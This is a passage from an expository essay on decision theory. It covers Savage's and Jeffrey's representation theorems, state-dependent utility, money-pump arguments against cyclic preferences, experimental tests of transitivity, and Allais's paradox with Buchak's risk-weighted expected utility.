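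A seventh postulate extends the theorem to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

Savage derives a probability from these by first ranking events. The agent considers horse 1 more likely to win than horse 2 if, with the trip as the prize, it would rather bet on horse 1. In the table, f and g are bets on horse 1 and horse 2, and f\* and g\* are bets on "1 or 3" and "2 or 3". By the sure-thing principle, the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers f\* to g\*, so it considers horse 1 likelier than horse 2 exactly when it considers "1 or 3" likelier than "2 or 3". Adding the same event to both sides preserves the ranking, just as adding the same number to both sides preserves an inequality.

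The postulate about small events then makes it possible to assign numerical probabilities. Suppose somebody tosses a coin ten times, and the agent is indifferent between bets on any of the 1,024 possible sequences. It would rather bet on horse 1 than on a list of 307 sequences, but would rather bet on a list of 308 than on horse 1. Its probability for horse 1 therefore lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024 (about 0.2998 and 0.3008). Further tosses narrow the interval to a single number. The coin serves the same purpose as the wheel, but nobody has to stipulate that it is fair, because its fairness here consists in the agent's indifference between the sequences.

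Each act with finitely many outcomes now assigns a probability to every outcome. Savage proved that the agent is indifferent between acts that assign the same probabilities to the same outcomes, and that its preferences over the resulting gambles meet the four conditions. The earlier theorem then gives the utility function.

The theorem makes strong assumptions about the agent and the world. Fishburn, in a survey of theories of this kind, identifies "constant acts" and "continuously divisible events" as distinguishing features of Savage's theory. Endless division requires infinitely many states, so a three-horse race is not enough unless one adds something like an unlimited series of coin tosses. Other versions of the approach use only finitely many states. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (undated) cites examples by Gul in 1992 and by Abdellaoui and Wakker in 2020.

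Constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state, cause more trouble. Savage counts any assignment of outcomes to states as an act, including one that leaves the walker of the first section dry with both hands free in a downpour. If an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, many of these acts are impossible to perform, yet the agent must rank them all.

### Ramsey's gambles and Jeffrey's propositions

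Ramsey had sketched a way to measure both quantities in 1926. He looked for a proposition whose truth does not matter to the agent in itself, and for which the agent is indifferent between "the trip if it is true, nothing if it is false" and the same bet reversed. The agent must then consider the proposition as likely as not, so it can serve as a fair coin for comparing differences in utility. If "A if true, D if false" is as good as "B if true, C if false", the step in utility from B to A equals the step from D to C. Once outcomes have utilities, they can be used to find the agent's other probabilities. For example, an agent indifferent between the dinner and a bet that yields the trip if horse 2 wins, and otherwise nothing, has a probability of 0.6 for horse 2. Fishburn credits Pfanzagl with completing the outline in the 1960s. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, shows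 that the proof rests on Hölder's theory of measurement. He argues that Ramsey was addressing the problem of how to measure partial belief, and that his solution is still unsurpassed in many respects.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that such gambles can require an agent to imagine bizarre causal connections, such as a coin toss that brings about a war. Bradley argues that one can interpret Ramsey's method so as to avoid Jeffrey's objection. Jeffrey's own solution was to stop separating acts, states and outcomes. In his theory an agent has preferences between propositions, and prefers A to B if it would rather A were true. The desirability of a proposition is the average over the ways in which it might be true, weighted by their probabilities. For incompatible A and B,

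des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the matching representation theorem in the 1960s. It assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that propositions, like Savage's events, can be divided endlessly. Two other conditions make utilities behave as averages. One requires "A or B" to lie between A and B in preference. The other provides a test of equal probability. The test applies when A and B are equally good and incompatible, and a third proposition, C, is better or worse than them and incompatible with both. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable, because the more probable one would have pulled the average further towards itself. Bolker requires the result to be the same for every such C.

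Jeffrey's agent never has to rank impossible acts, but its preferences no longer determine its probabilities. For example, the agent might give dry weather and rain a probability of ½ each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Its preferences stay the same if we multiply the probability of every proposition A by 1 + des(A)/2 and divide A's desirability by the same number.

| | P(dry) | des(dry) | P(rain) | des(rain) |
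|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ½ | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| After | ¾ | ⅔ | ¼ | −2 |

If no proposition has a desirability of −2 or less, the new numbers satisfy the averaging formula and rank all propositions as before. The same preferences therefore fit both an agent that thinks rain is as likely as not and one that thinks it is unlikely.

In Savage's framework, one can hold the prize fixed and vary the event, or the reverse. In Jeffrey's, each proposition has its own probability and desirability, and a change in one can offset a change in the other, so different sets of probabilities and desirabilities can fit the same preferences. The probabilities become unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because the multiplier that converts them into an alternative set would be negative for some propositions. The philosopher James Joyce instead restored uniqueness by adding the agent's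 judgements about which propositions are likelier, so preferences are no longer the only evidence.

### When a prize is worth more in one state

Savage's probabilities are unique only because he assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. Aumann questioned this assumption in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which Jacques Drèze printed as an appendix to one of his own papers in 1987. Suppose a man loves his wife, who needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He can have $100 if she lives, or $100 if a fair coin lands heads. He would rather bet on his wife, because money would mean little to him without her. By Savage's method, this preference would mean that he considers her survival more likely than heads, which he doesn't.

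To put numbers on the case, suppose that any sum of money matters twice as much to him if she lives. Take an act that pays an amount with utility x if she dies and one with utility y if she lives, both measured on the scale that applies if she dies. With probabilities of ½ and ½, its expected utility is

½ × x + ½ × 2y = ½x + y.

We can also describe him as someone who gives her death a probability of ⅓ and her survival ⅔, and who values money equally in both cases. The same act then has an expected utility of ⅓x + ⅔y. For every act, the first total is one and a half times the second, so the two descriptions predict the same choices. Adding bets on a roulette wheel doesn't distinguish them either. He is indifferent between $100 if she lives and a two-in-three chance of $100 whatever happens, so Anscombe and Aumann's test gives her survival a probability of ⅔, although he believes it is ½.

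The problem is general. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proves that an agent's choices stay the same if we replace its probabilities with any others that give positive probability to every state that had it before, and multiply the utility in each state by the ratio of the old probability to the new. Without the assumption that utility is independent of the state, preferences show at most which states the agent ignores.

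Savage's postulates exclude some kinds of state dependence. If an agent prefers a sun hat to an umbrella in one state and the umbrella to the sun hat in another, it violates his third postulate, and its choices reveal this. But a uniform stretch of the utility scale within one state violates no postulate, so the agent's choices don't reveal it. The problem therefore arises when money makes more difference to the agent in one state than in another. Grief that makes every outcome in one state worse by the same amount doesn't cause this problem, because it changes no choices.

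Savage replied later that month. He accepted that the difficulty was serious, but thought one could keep the theory by describing outcomes fully and being willing to consider strange ones. He wrote that he could imagine the lady dying in the medical sense and yet returning to her husband in good health, though he admitted that such talk might seem grotesque.

Savage's solution is to define the outcomes as "$100 with my wife alive" and "$100 without her". The husband could plausibly have stable preferences over these, but the theorem then requires an impossible act, one that yields the first outcome in the state where she dies. Coarser outcomes avoid such acts, but then the value of money again depends on whether she lives. Anyone modelling the husband has to accept one of these problems, and can't tell from his preferences alone whether the resulting probability is his.

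This matters to anyone who wants to learn from his opinion. A doctor who inferred that opinion from his bets would think him more hopeful than he is. The doctor could not correct the error by watching him react to new test results, because the results multiply the odds by the same factor under both descriptions.

### Whether the functions describe the agent

Even if we grant that utility is the same in every state, Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences fit beliefs that are not probabilities, provided that one also changes the rule for combining beliefs with utilities. His example replaces each probability p with 9p + 1, so that certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1. The three horses then have scores of 3.7, 5.5 and 2.8. To value an act, multiply each utility by the score, subtract the utility, and add the results. For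 the act with the trip, the dinner and nothing, this gives

(3.7 − 1) × 1 + (5.5 − 1) × 0.6 + (2.8 − 1) × 0 = 5.4,

which is nine times the original 0.6. Every other act's value also rises ninefold, so the ranking is the same.

The following rival is harder to dismiss as only a change of units. Let an agent's confidence in any event be the square of the probability we originally assigned it, and let the agent weight the event by the square root of that confidence. Its confidence in each of two evenly matched horses is only ¼, but it bets boldly, as though each had a ½ chance of winning. Its preferences are exactly those of an agent with coherent beliefs and no special attitude to risk.

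Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, concluded more broadly that proving an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility does not show that the agent actually does so, just as a cash machine can be represented as a bank teller without being one. In their example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer describe his actual beliefs and desires.

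The claim that no mind could be in that state rests on a further claim about how preferences are tied to beliefs and desires, and Meacham and Weisberg ask what supports it. If the further claim is a hypothesis about people, the evidence is against it. People drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, and psychologists have models that predict such choices better than expected utility does. If it concerns only agents that meet all the conditions, nobody has observed such an agent. If "belief" is defined as whatever number the theorem produces, people who violate the conditions have no beliefs, and everyone else maximises expected utility automatically, so the advice to do so is empty.

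The same gap affects the argument that rational agents must maximise expected utility because their preferences must meet the conditions. Suppose Jones would do best, by his own beliefs and desires, to drink the whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. His choices may still match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility, so he can meet every condition while ignoring what he wants.

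The philosopher David Christensen tried to close the gap with the norm that anyone more confident of B than of A ought to prefer a prize on B. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this does not force confidence to be a probability, because any function that puts events in the same order satisfies the norm. The bold agent's squares also satisfy it. Zynda accepts this and treats only what all the rival descriptions share as real, so an agent can think A is more likely than B but cannot think A is much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much. People don't hesitate when choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on a president being an alien, but they would take longer to decide which of two politicians is more likely to be an alien. The size of the difference in confidence seems to explain why.

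*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a more moderate realism. We could record the length of a rod as 10 to the power of its length in metres. We would then multiply the numbers instead of adding them when we laid two rods end to end, and we would have to rewrite the laws of physics, but the rods would be the same. On this view, a new description of an agent merely rewrites the old one if it converts the old belief scores one for one, converts the rule to match, and still lets beliefs and utilities vary independently. Zynda's scale from 1 to 10 meets these conditions. The husband's two descriptions do not, and neither does the bold agent, at least if we take its boldness to be a separate trait of its mind. The philosopher Alan Hájek had asked why anyone should privilege the probabilities over Zynda's scores, and the answer on this view is that both can represent the same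 beliefs. The view separates real rivals from apparent ones, but it does not show which of the real ones is true, and preferences can't show that either.

Constructivists hold that preferences are all there is to represent, and that probabilities summarise them just as utilities do on the view that follows Ramsey. On this account, Holmes is not secretly a Moriarty, and all the rival descriptions of an agent's preferences are equivalent. The theorems are then exactly as informative as they look. But a bettor's confidence can no longer explain a bet. There would also be no fact about whether the husband gives his wife an even chance, which is hard to accept, because he could tell us whether he does.

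Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, wants to start with probabilities justified independently of action and derive a norm for preferences from them. Joyce had derived such probabilities from the aim of having beliefs close to the truth. Meacham and Weisberg themselves would leave the nature of belief and desire to psychology and defend maximising expected utility as one would an ethical claim, by its fit with considered judgements.

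They also dismiss the final fallback claim that agents need only act as if they maximised expected utility. They argue that this conclusion merely restates the conditions on preferences, so the theorem is beside the point. This seems right as a criticism of an argument about rationality, but it has less force against someone who wants to predict choices. The conditions only relate preferences to one another, whereas one can use three probabilities and three utilities, found from a few comparisons with a wheel, to predict the agent's choice between any two bets on the race. Such a prediction holds for the husband whichever description of him is true, so one would have to ask him before concluding that he expects his wife to live.

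## The professor's contracts: preferences that form a cycle

In 1955, a university offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays a lot more. She prefers the associate post to the assistant one because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and she prefers the full post to the associate one for the same reason. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson has the dean offer her these trades in turn for $20 each. After three trades, she is back to the full professorship and has lost $60, and the dean offers her the first trade again.

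Call the full professorship A, the associate B and the assistant C. Her preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, so a utility function for them would need

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which makes u(A) greater than itself. She therefore lacks even an ordinal utility function, whatever she thinks about gambles.

The professor need not be confused, since her choices follow a rule. She goes by salary when the salaries are far apart and by title when they are close. Other simple rules also produce cycles. Suppose a red die has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, a green die has 1, 6 and 8, and a blue die has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. Red beats green, green beats blue, and blue beats red, each with probability 5/9. Anyone who prefers whichever of two dice is more likely to win will therefore have preferences that form a cycle.

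A weaker model, which assigns numbers to pairs of options instead of single options, does fit such preferences. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes a function v(x, y) that is positive when the agent prefers x to y and satisfies v(x, y) = −v(y, x). Expected utility is the special case in which v(x, y) is the expected utility of x minus that of y. For the candidate, let each step in title count 3, a salary gap of $500 count 2 and a gap of $1,000 count 7. Then v(A, B) and v(B, C) are both 3 − 2 = 1, but v(A, C) is 6 − 7 = −1. The cycle arises because doubling the salary gap more than doubles its weight. The model predicts her choice from any two contracts, but it needs a further rule to predict her choice from all three.

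### The Standard Money Pump and foresight

The dean's scheme works on a candidate who treats each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson thinks an argument that relies on this proves little. If the dean knows which offers are coming and the candidate doesn't, her loss may show only that he knows more. So we will assume she sees the whole schedule in advance.

In the Standard Money Pump, the dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, and finally B for A less $20. The candidate can use backward induction, predicting her later choices and treating them as fixed when she chooses now. If she held B at the last offer, she would pay the $20, because we assume that she prefers A to B by more than that. At the middle offer, accepting B would therefore leave her with A less $20, while refusing would leave her with C. She prefers C, so she would refuse. At the opening offer, accepting means ending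 up with C, and refusing means keeping A. She accepts, then turns down the next trade and keeps C, the assistant professorship. Her preferences are still cyclic, but the dean makes no money.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson repairs the argument by putting the charge first. The dean offers to let the candidate keep A and to make no more offers if she pays $20. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B for free. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C, also for free. She can keep A without paying by refusing all three offers. Her reasoning is easiest to follow backward from the last offer.

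| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last: C for A | C | A | Accepts, since C ≻ A |
| Middle: B for A | B | C, through the last offer | Accepts, since B ≻ C |
| Opening: pay $20 and keep A | A less $20 | B, through the middle offer | Accepts, since she prefers A less $20 to B |

So she pays $20 for a contract that was already hers. She pays because she looks ahead, even though foresight protected her in the Standard Money Pump. If adding a penny to every option never changes her preferences, the dean can lengthen the schedule until she pays more than $1 million.

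The argument relies on these assumptions:

- Someone could make her these offers, she would know all of them in advance, and she could carry out any plan for answering them.
- Decision-tree separability holds, so only what she can still reach matters to a choice.
- If she strictly prefers one option to another, she would give up something, however little, to get it.
- As long as she has made no mistake, she is rational and trusts herself to remain so while she makes none.
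- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept free.
- If preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational everywhere.

Without the assumption that she would pay something, the professor could avoid exploitation by never paying for anything. The assumption might fail for an agent that cares only about things that come in indivisible units. Gustafsson proposes having such an agent accept a small probability of losing a unit instead, though the dean then profits only some of the time.

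The assumption about trust explains why the charge has to come first. Another version keeps the Standard Money Pump but repeats any offer the candidate refuses, up to three offers in total. If she expects to choose rationally at every point, she again ends up with A less $20. But suppose she expects that if she accepted the opening trade, she would later blunder and end up with C, whereas if she refused it, she would end up with B. Accepting would then be a mistake, so she expects to blunder only after a mistake. An agent that has been rational so far can still doubt what it would do after a mistake, so this version doesn't force her to pay.

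In the Upfront Money Pump, the professor cannot avoid paying by doubting that she would stay rational after a mistake, because the proof assumes nothing about what she would do after one. Suppose she could reach the last offer without a mistake. She would still be rational there and would take C. Foreseeing this at the middle offer, she should have taken B, so refusing B was a mistake after all. Now suppose she could reach the middle offer without a mistake. She would take B there, and foreseeing that, she should have paid the $20. Refusing the opening offer is therefore a mistake.

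### Refusing to trade

A natural reply is that she can stop trading. But to keep A for nothing, she must refuse C at the last offer, when she prefers C to A and no further offers can follow. If she refuses, something other than her preferences between the contracts determines her choice. She may be keeping to an earlier plan, which means giving up decision-tree separability in favour of resolute choice. Or she may care about having paid for A when she could have kept it free, in which case we have described the outcomes in too little detail. Gustafsson rejects both defences. In any case, they show only how an agent with cyclic preferences might stay safe by not acting on some of them, not that the cycle is a good guide to choice.

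A subtler version of the reply is self-regulation, which forbids any step that could lead the candidate, through permitted choices, to an option she would not have picked from the full list, if she can avoid it. She would never pick A less $20 from a list that also contained A, B and C, since it is better only than B, and A is better than both. She should therefore refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers that the reasoning in the last section still applies to her, because even if she refuses the opening offer, she has to say what she would do at the next one.

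He also builds a money pump that self-regulation does not block. Suppose the professor holds a ticket giving an equal chance of each contract. After the draw, the dean will offer to swap the contract she drew for the one she prefers to it, for $40. If her preferences are strong enough, she will accept the offer whichever contract she drew, so if she refuses to deal with him now, she will end up with the same equal chances less $40. She would do better to pay him $20 now to go away. Both results she can foresee are worse than her original ticket, so self-regulation rules out neither, and she pays the $20.

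### Cycles with reasons behind them

Defenders of cyclic preferences have better examples than the candidate with a crude rule about salaries. In a 1990 paper, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that delivers an electric current, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may turn the dial up by one and collect $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Each step looks worth taking, yet at 1,000 he would be in agony and would gladly return his $10 million to go back to 0. Quinn did not think the man had to be confused about any of these comparisons.

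Gustafsson points out that his coffee drinker can indirectly tell one lump of sugar from two, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps do not. Similarly, some step on the dial must change how the man's setting compares with 0, which could give him a reason to refuse that step. If that reason is never worth $10,000, his preferences still form a cycle. Quinn advised choosing a sensible stopping point in advance and keeping to it. This is resolute choice again, so even Quinn, who defends the man's preferences, does not recommend acting on each of them as it comes up.

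The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels make the stronger claim that "better than" itself is not transitive. Compared with a year of torture, a slightly milder pain that lasts many times longer seems worse. A still milder pain that lasts many times longer again seems worse still. After enough such steps, the pain is something like a faint headache that lasts for an immensely long time, and many people judge the headache better than the torture. Temkin thinks this happens because different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration counts heavily between two similar pains, but hardly at all between agony and a nuisance.

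The money pump is a limited objection here. If value really were cyclic, an agent with the corresponding preferences would be right about each pair and still exploitable, so the pump would show that accurate preferences can lose an agent money. The philosopher John Broome has defended a different answer, that transitivity is part of the meaning of comparatives such as "better than" and "taller than". If so, one of the judgements in the sequence must be false. The least reliable are probably those about immense durations, because nobody has lived through one, though this is only a suspicion. The sequence remains the best reason to think that a careful agent could end up with cyclic preferences.

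### Bad preferences or bad company

The candidate loses money only because she meets a dean who knows her preferences and wants her $20. Most people never meet someone like that. Someone might conclude that a cycle is a risk, like an allergy to something rare, and that an agent who is never exploited has nothing to correct.

Gustafsson answers that there is no such thing as rational luck, meaning that whether an agent is rational should not depend on who happens to make it an offer. On this view, the dean's offers reveal a flaw already in the candidate's preferences. He has no information that she lacks, and her own ranking leads her to pay. This seems right, but it means we can't use the argument to predict anything. Gustafsson himself says he does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are useless or likely to have bad effects.

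The no-luck principle also fits awkwardly with another of his choices. In a variant, the candidate always ends up paying for a contract she could have had free, but the dean may have to hand over a different contract to get her money. Gustafsson doesn't count this as exploitation. He says that if choosing a worse sequence than one could have had were enough to show irrationality, then agents who are clearly rational would also count as irrational in some cases with infinitely many trades. So whether an agent counts as irrational depends partly on whether someone else gains without giving anything up, which is odd if the fault lies in the preferences alone.

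An older objection to cyclic preferences is that whichever of the three contracts the candidate takes, she prefers another that was available. This objection doesn't require anyone to trade with her. Gustafsson notes that the philosopher Donald Davidson and his colleagues may have meant only this when they introduced the dean in a 1955 paper. The term "money pump" appeared ten years later. A defender of cyclic preferences can answer that choosing an option that isn't best is no error when no option is best. This objection is therefore less damaging than the money pump, but it applies to far more agents.

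### From cycles to full transitivity

Transitivity rules out both cycles of strict preference and the coffee drinker's pattern of two indifferences and one preference. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work directly on the coffee drinker's pattern.

Small charges turn the mixture into a cycle. Three lumps cost 2 cents, two cost 1 cent and one is free. If taste matters enough, the drinker prefers three lumps for 2 cents to one free lump. The drinker also prefers one free lump to two for 1 cent, because they taste the same and the free cup is cheaper. For the same reason, the drinker prefers two lumps for 1 cent to three for 2 cents, which completes the cycle and lets the dean proceed as before.

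This step assumes that a small charge always breaks a tie, which is close to assuming part of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between a trip to Austin and a trip to Boston, even if the Boston trip costs an extra dollar. Gustafsson replies that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, so his separate pump against gaps applies to it. He also gives an argument that needs no charges. Let A, B and C now be any three options with A ≽ B, B ≽ C and C ≻ A, and consider three gambles on which of three events occurs.

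| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

G₁ yields something at least as good as G₂ does in every event, and something better in event 3. If such an advantage makes a gamble better, then G₁ ≻ G₂, and the same reasoning gives G₂ ≻ G₃ and G₃ ≻ G₁. This argument relies on a dominance principle that some critics of independence may also question.

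Both routes use completeness. When A ≽ B and B ≽ C hold but A ≽ C does not, completeness implies that C ≻ A, so the preferences form a cycle. Without completeness, the agent might have a preferential gap between A and C, and the dean would then have no cycle to exploit. Someone who rejects completeness can therefore accept that cycles are irrational without accepting that rationality requires transitivity.

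### Cycles in human choice

In 1969, Tversky looked for people who choose as the candidate does. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes his method. He used five gambles whose chances of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected the same people to choose the safer gamble when comparing the two extremes, because the difference in probability would then be too large to ignore.

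Eighteen students first chose between neighbouring gambles and between the two extremes, three times for each pair. Eight showed the expected switch and returned for the main experiment, in which they chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. In each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Because people do not always answer the same question the same way, Tversky tested a statistical condition called weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. He reported that five of the eight students violated it significantly.

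Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that this condition is the wrong test. In their example, a student's adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearest meeting place. Over the term she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her ranking is transitive on every day. Voters with transitive preferences can produce a cyclic majority in the same way.

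They propose a test that such a person passes. If somebody's ranking is transitive on each occasion but may change between occasions, their choice frequencies must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The adviser's total is ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, the highest value allowed. Six of Tversky's eight selected students had frequencies outside the limits that conditions of this kind set, but only one by more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unselected students and three sets of gambles. One student violated the limits significantly on both sets with cash prizes, and nobody did on the set with gift certificates. They therefore attribute most apparent cycles to transitive preferences that change over time, rather than to random error.

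Their test is lenient, however. Someone who really has the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x but chooses against it by mistake a third of the time would produce exactly the same frequencies as the adviser, and so would also pass. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

Ranyard and colleagues compared specific models on Tversky's data and four replications, with 116 participants in all. A model that produces cyclic majorities fitted best for 34 of them. This count is probably low, since 26 of the 116 were screened out early and left no usable data. The cycles were also partly predictable. A separate set of choices suggested that 29 people would show a cycle, and 19 of them did, compared with 4 of 31 others. But the adviser also has a cyclic majority. Only 18 people were best described by a model that breaks the stricter condition, and none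 of them came from the 2011 experiment, though 18 is still more than we would expect from occasional chance results.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to distinguish real cycles from errors by timing people's choices. Choices between nearly equal options are slow and error-prone, so a cycle that results from errors should contain at least one slow choice. For the average participant, every choice was fast in 54% of apparent cycles in one of the two data sets and 90% in the other. They also use a stricter test, which requires the more frequent choice to stay ahead however early the cut-off time is. One participant who passed it chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But the same participant chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials.

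They regard this as conclusive evidence that some preferences are not transitive, which goes a little too far. The inference depends on people choosing faster when their preferences are stronger. If the adviser took equally long over every choice, whatever the distances, the test would classify her as having a genuine cycle. There is considerable evidence that people comparing gambles do choose faster when their preferences are stronger, so the result makes it more likely that some of them have real cycles.

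Evidence from other tasks also suggests that a minority of people make cyclic choices. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), 25 subjects, or 16.2%, made choices that were inconsistent along a chain of options without directly reversing any choice between two of them. Most subjects came close to being consistent. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reports cycles in majority choices between snacks, but those majorities pool 31 people, each of whom may have had a transitive ranking.

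People who violate such conditions do not always stand by their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which standard conditions they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then let them reconsider any choices between gambles that conflicted with their answers. Many wanted to follow the conditions and changed their choices to fit. They treated the violation as a mistake, as the candidate might if someone showed her the dean's schedule. By contrast, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) concludes that anyone who understands the conflict and refuses to revise apparently regards the violation as rational.

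## Allais's lotteries: when a shared chance changes the choice

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate independence and, unlike most people caught in a cycle, see nothing to correct. The first choice is between

- L₁: $1 million for certain;
- L₂: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between

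- L₃: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing;
- L₄: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose L₁ and L₄. L₁ makes them rich for certain, while L₂ might leave them with nothing. In the second choice they will probably get nothing either way, so they give up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as large.

No utility function fits both choices. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃ requires

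u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀ and

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀.

Subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides of the first inequality and 0.89u₀ from both sides of the second gives

0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ and

0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

These contradict each other whatever the three numbers are, so a more sharply curved utility function doesn't help.

In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed states the problem with a prize that depends on a number drawn at random from 1 to 100, which makes the conflict with independence easier to see.

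| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L₂ | nothing | $5M | $1M |
| L₃ | $1M | $1M | nothing |
| L₄ | nothing | $5M | nothing |

L₁ and L₂ yield the same prize on tickets 12–100, and so do L₃ and L₄. On the first eleven tickets, L₁ is identical to L₃, and L₂ is identical to L₄. Let S be a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, which is what L₂ and L₄ offer on those eleven tickets. By independence, someone who prefers L₁ to L₂ must prefer $1 million to S, and someone who prefers L₄ to L₃ must prefer S to $1 million.

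Savage at first made Allais's choices himself, but he changed his mind about the second pair after laying the lotteries out as numbered tickets. Nielsen and Rehbeck quote his comment on the reversal, "I have corrected an error," at the beginning of their paper.

### Giving more weight to the worst case

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks there was no error. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that an agent's utilities and probabilities alone do not settle which gamble it should choose. The agent must also decide how much the worse possibilities matter compared with the better ones, and rational agents can decide this differently.

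Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, sets out the resulting rule, risk-weighted expected utility. A gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each step up in utility to the next better outcome, with each step multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls. If r(p) = p, the rule gives ordinary expected utility.

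Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p².

| | Step from nothing to $1M | Step from $1M to $5M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 1² = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L₂ | 0.99² = 0.9801 | 0.10² = 0.01 | 0.9901 |
| L₃ | 0.11² = 0.0121 | 0 | 0.0121 |
| L₄ | 0.10² = 0.01 | 0.10² = 0.01 | 0.02 |

This agent makes Allais's choices. In both pairs, the chance of $5 million adds 0.01 to the value of the riskier lottery. But going from L₁ to L₂ lowers the chance of getting at least $1 million from 100% to 99%, which subtracts 0.0199, while going from L₃ to L₄ lowers it from 11% to 10%, which subtracts only 0.0021. For an expected utility maximiser, each reduction would subtract 0.01.

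The example doesn't depend on finely tuned utilities. If the utility of receiving nothing is set to 0, the agent with the same risk function makes Allais's choices whenever the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of $1 million.

Buchak's other example is a choice between a dull job with a utility of 4 and a start-up with an expected utility of 4.01. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing, which has a utility of 1, and its better outcomes have utilities of 4, 6 and 7. A cautious agent with r(p) = p² values the start-up at only 3.10 and takes the dull job. An agent with r(p) = √p, which gives extra weight to the better outcomes, values the start-up at 4.88 and takes it. The two agents can agree about every outcome and every probability and still choose differently.

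This separates two reasons for turning down a risky bet. Further money may add less and less utility, and the agent may care more about the worse outcomes. Buchak proves a representation theorem in which preferences fix the probabilities, the risk function, and the utility function (up to its unit and zero point). The theorem replaces the sure-thing principle with two weaker conditions, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One secures a unique probability for each event, and the other secures the risk function through a restricted form of separability.

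Allais himself proposed adjusting a gamble's expected utility for how widely its utilities are spread and how lopsided the spread is. Such rules can make an agent refuse a gamble that could only benefit it. For example, an agent that subtracts the variance from the average would refuse a free 1% chance of a prize with a utility of 10, because the average is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99. Buchak's agent never refuses such a gamble, because r doesn't fall as the chance of doing well rises.

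Someone could also defend Allais's choices by redescribing the outcomes. Ending up with nothing is arguably worse after turning down a sure million than after losing a long shot. If so, "nothing" is a different outcome in L₂ than in L₄, and the contradiction disappears. The philosophers Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson develop this idea in Jeffrey's framework. It faces Gustafsson's worry that fine enough descriptions make any choices consistent. The agent would also have to rank impossible gambles, such as one that yields "nothing, after turning down a sure million" when nobody had offered a sure million.

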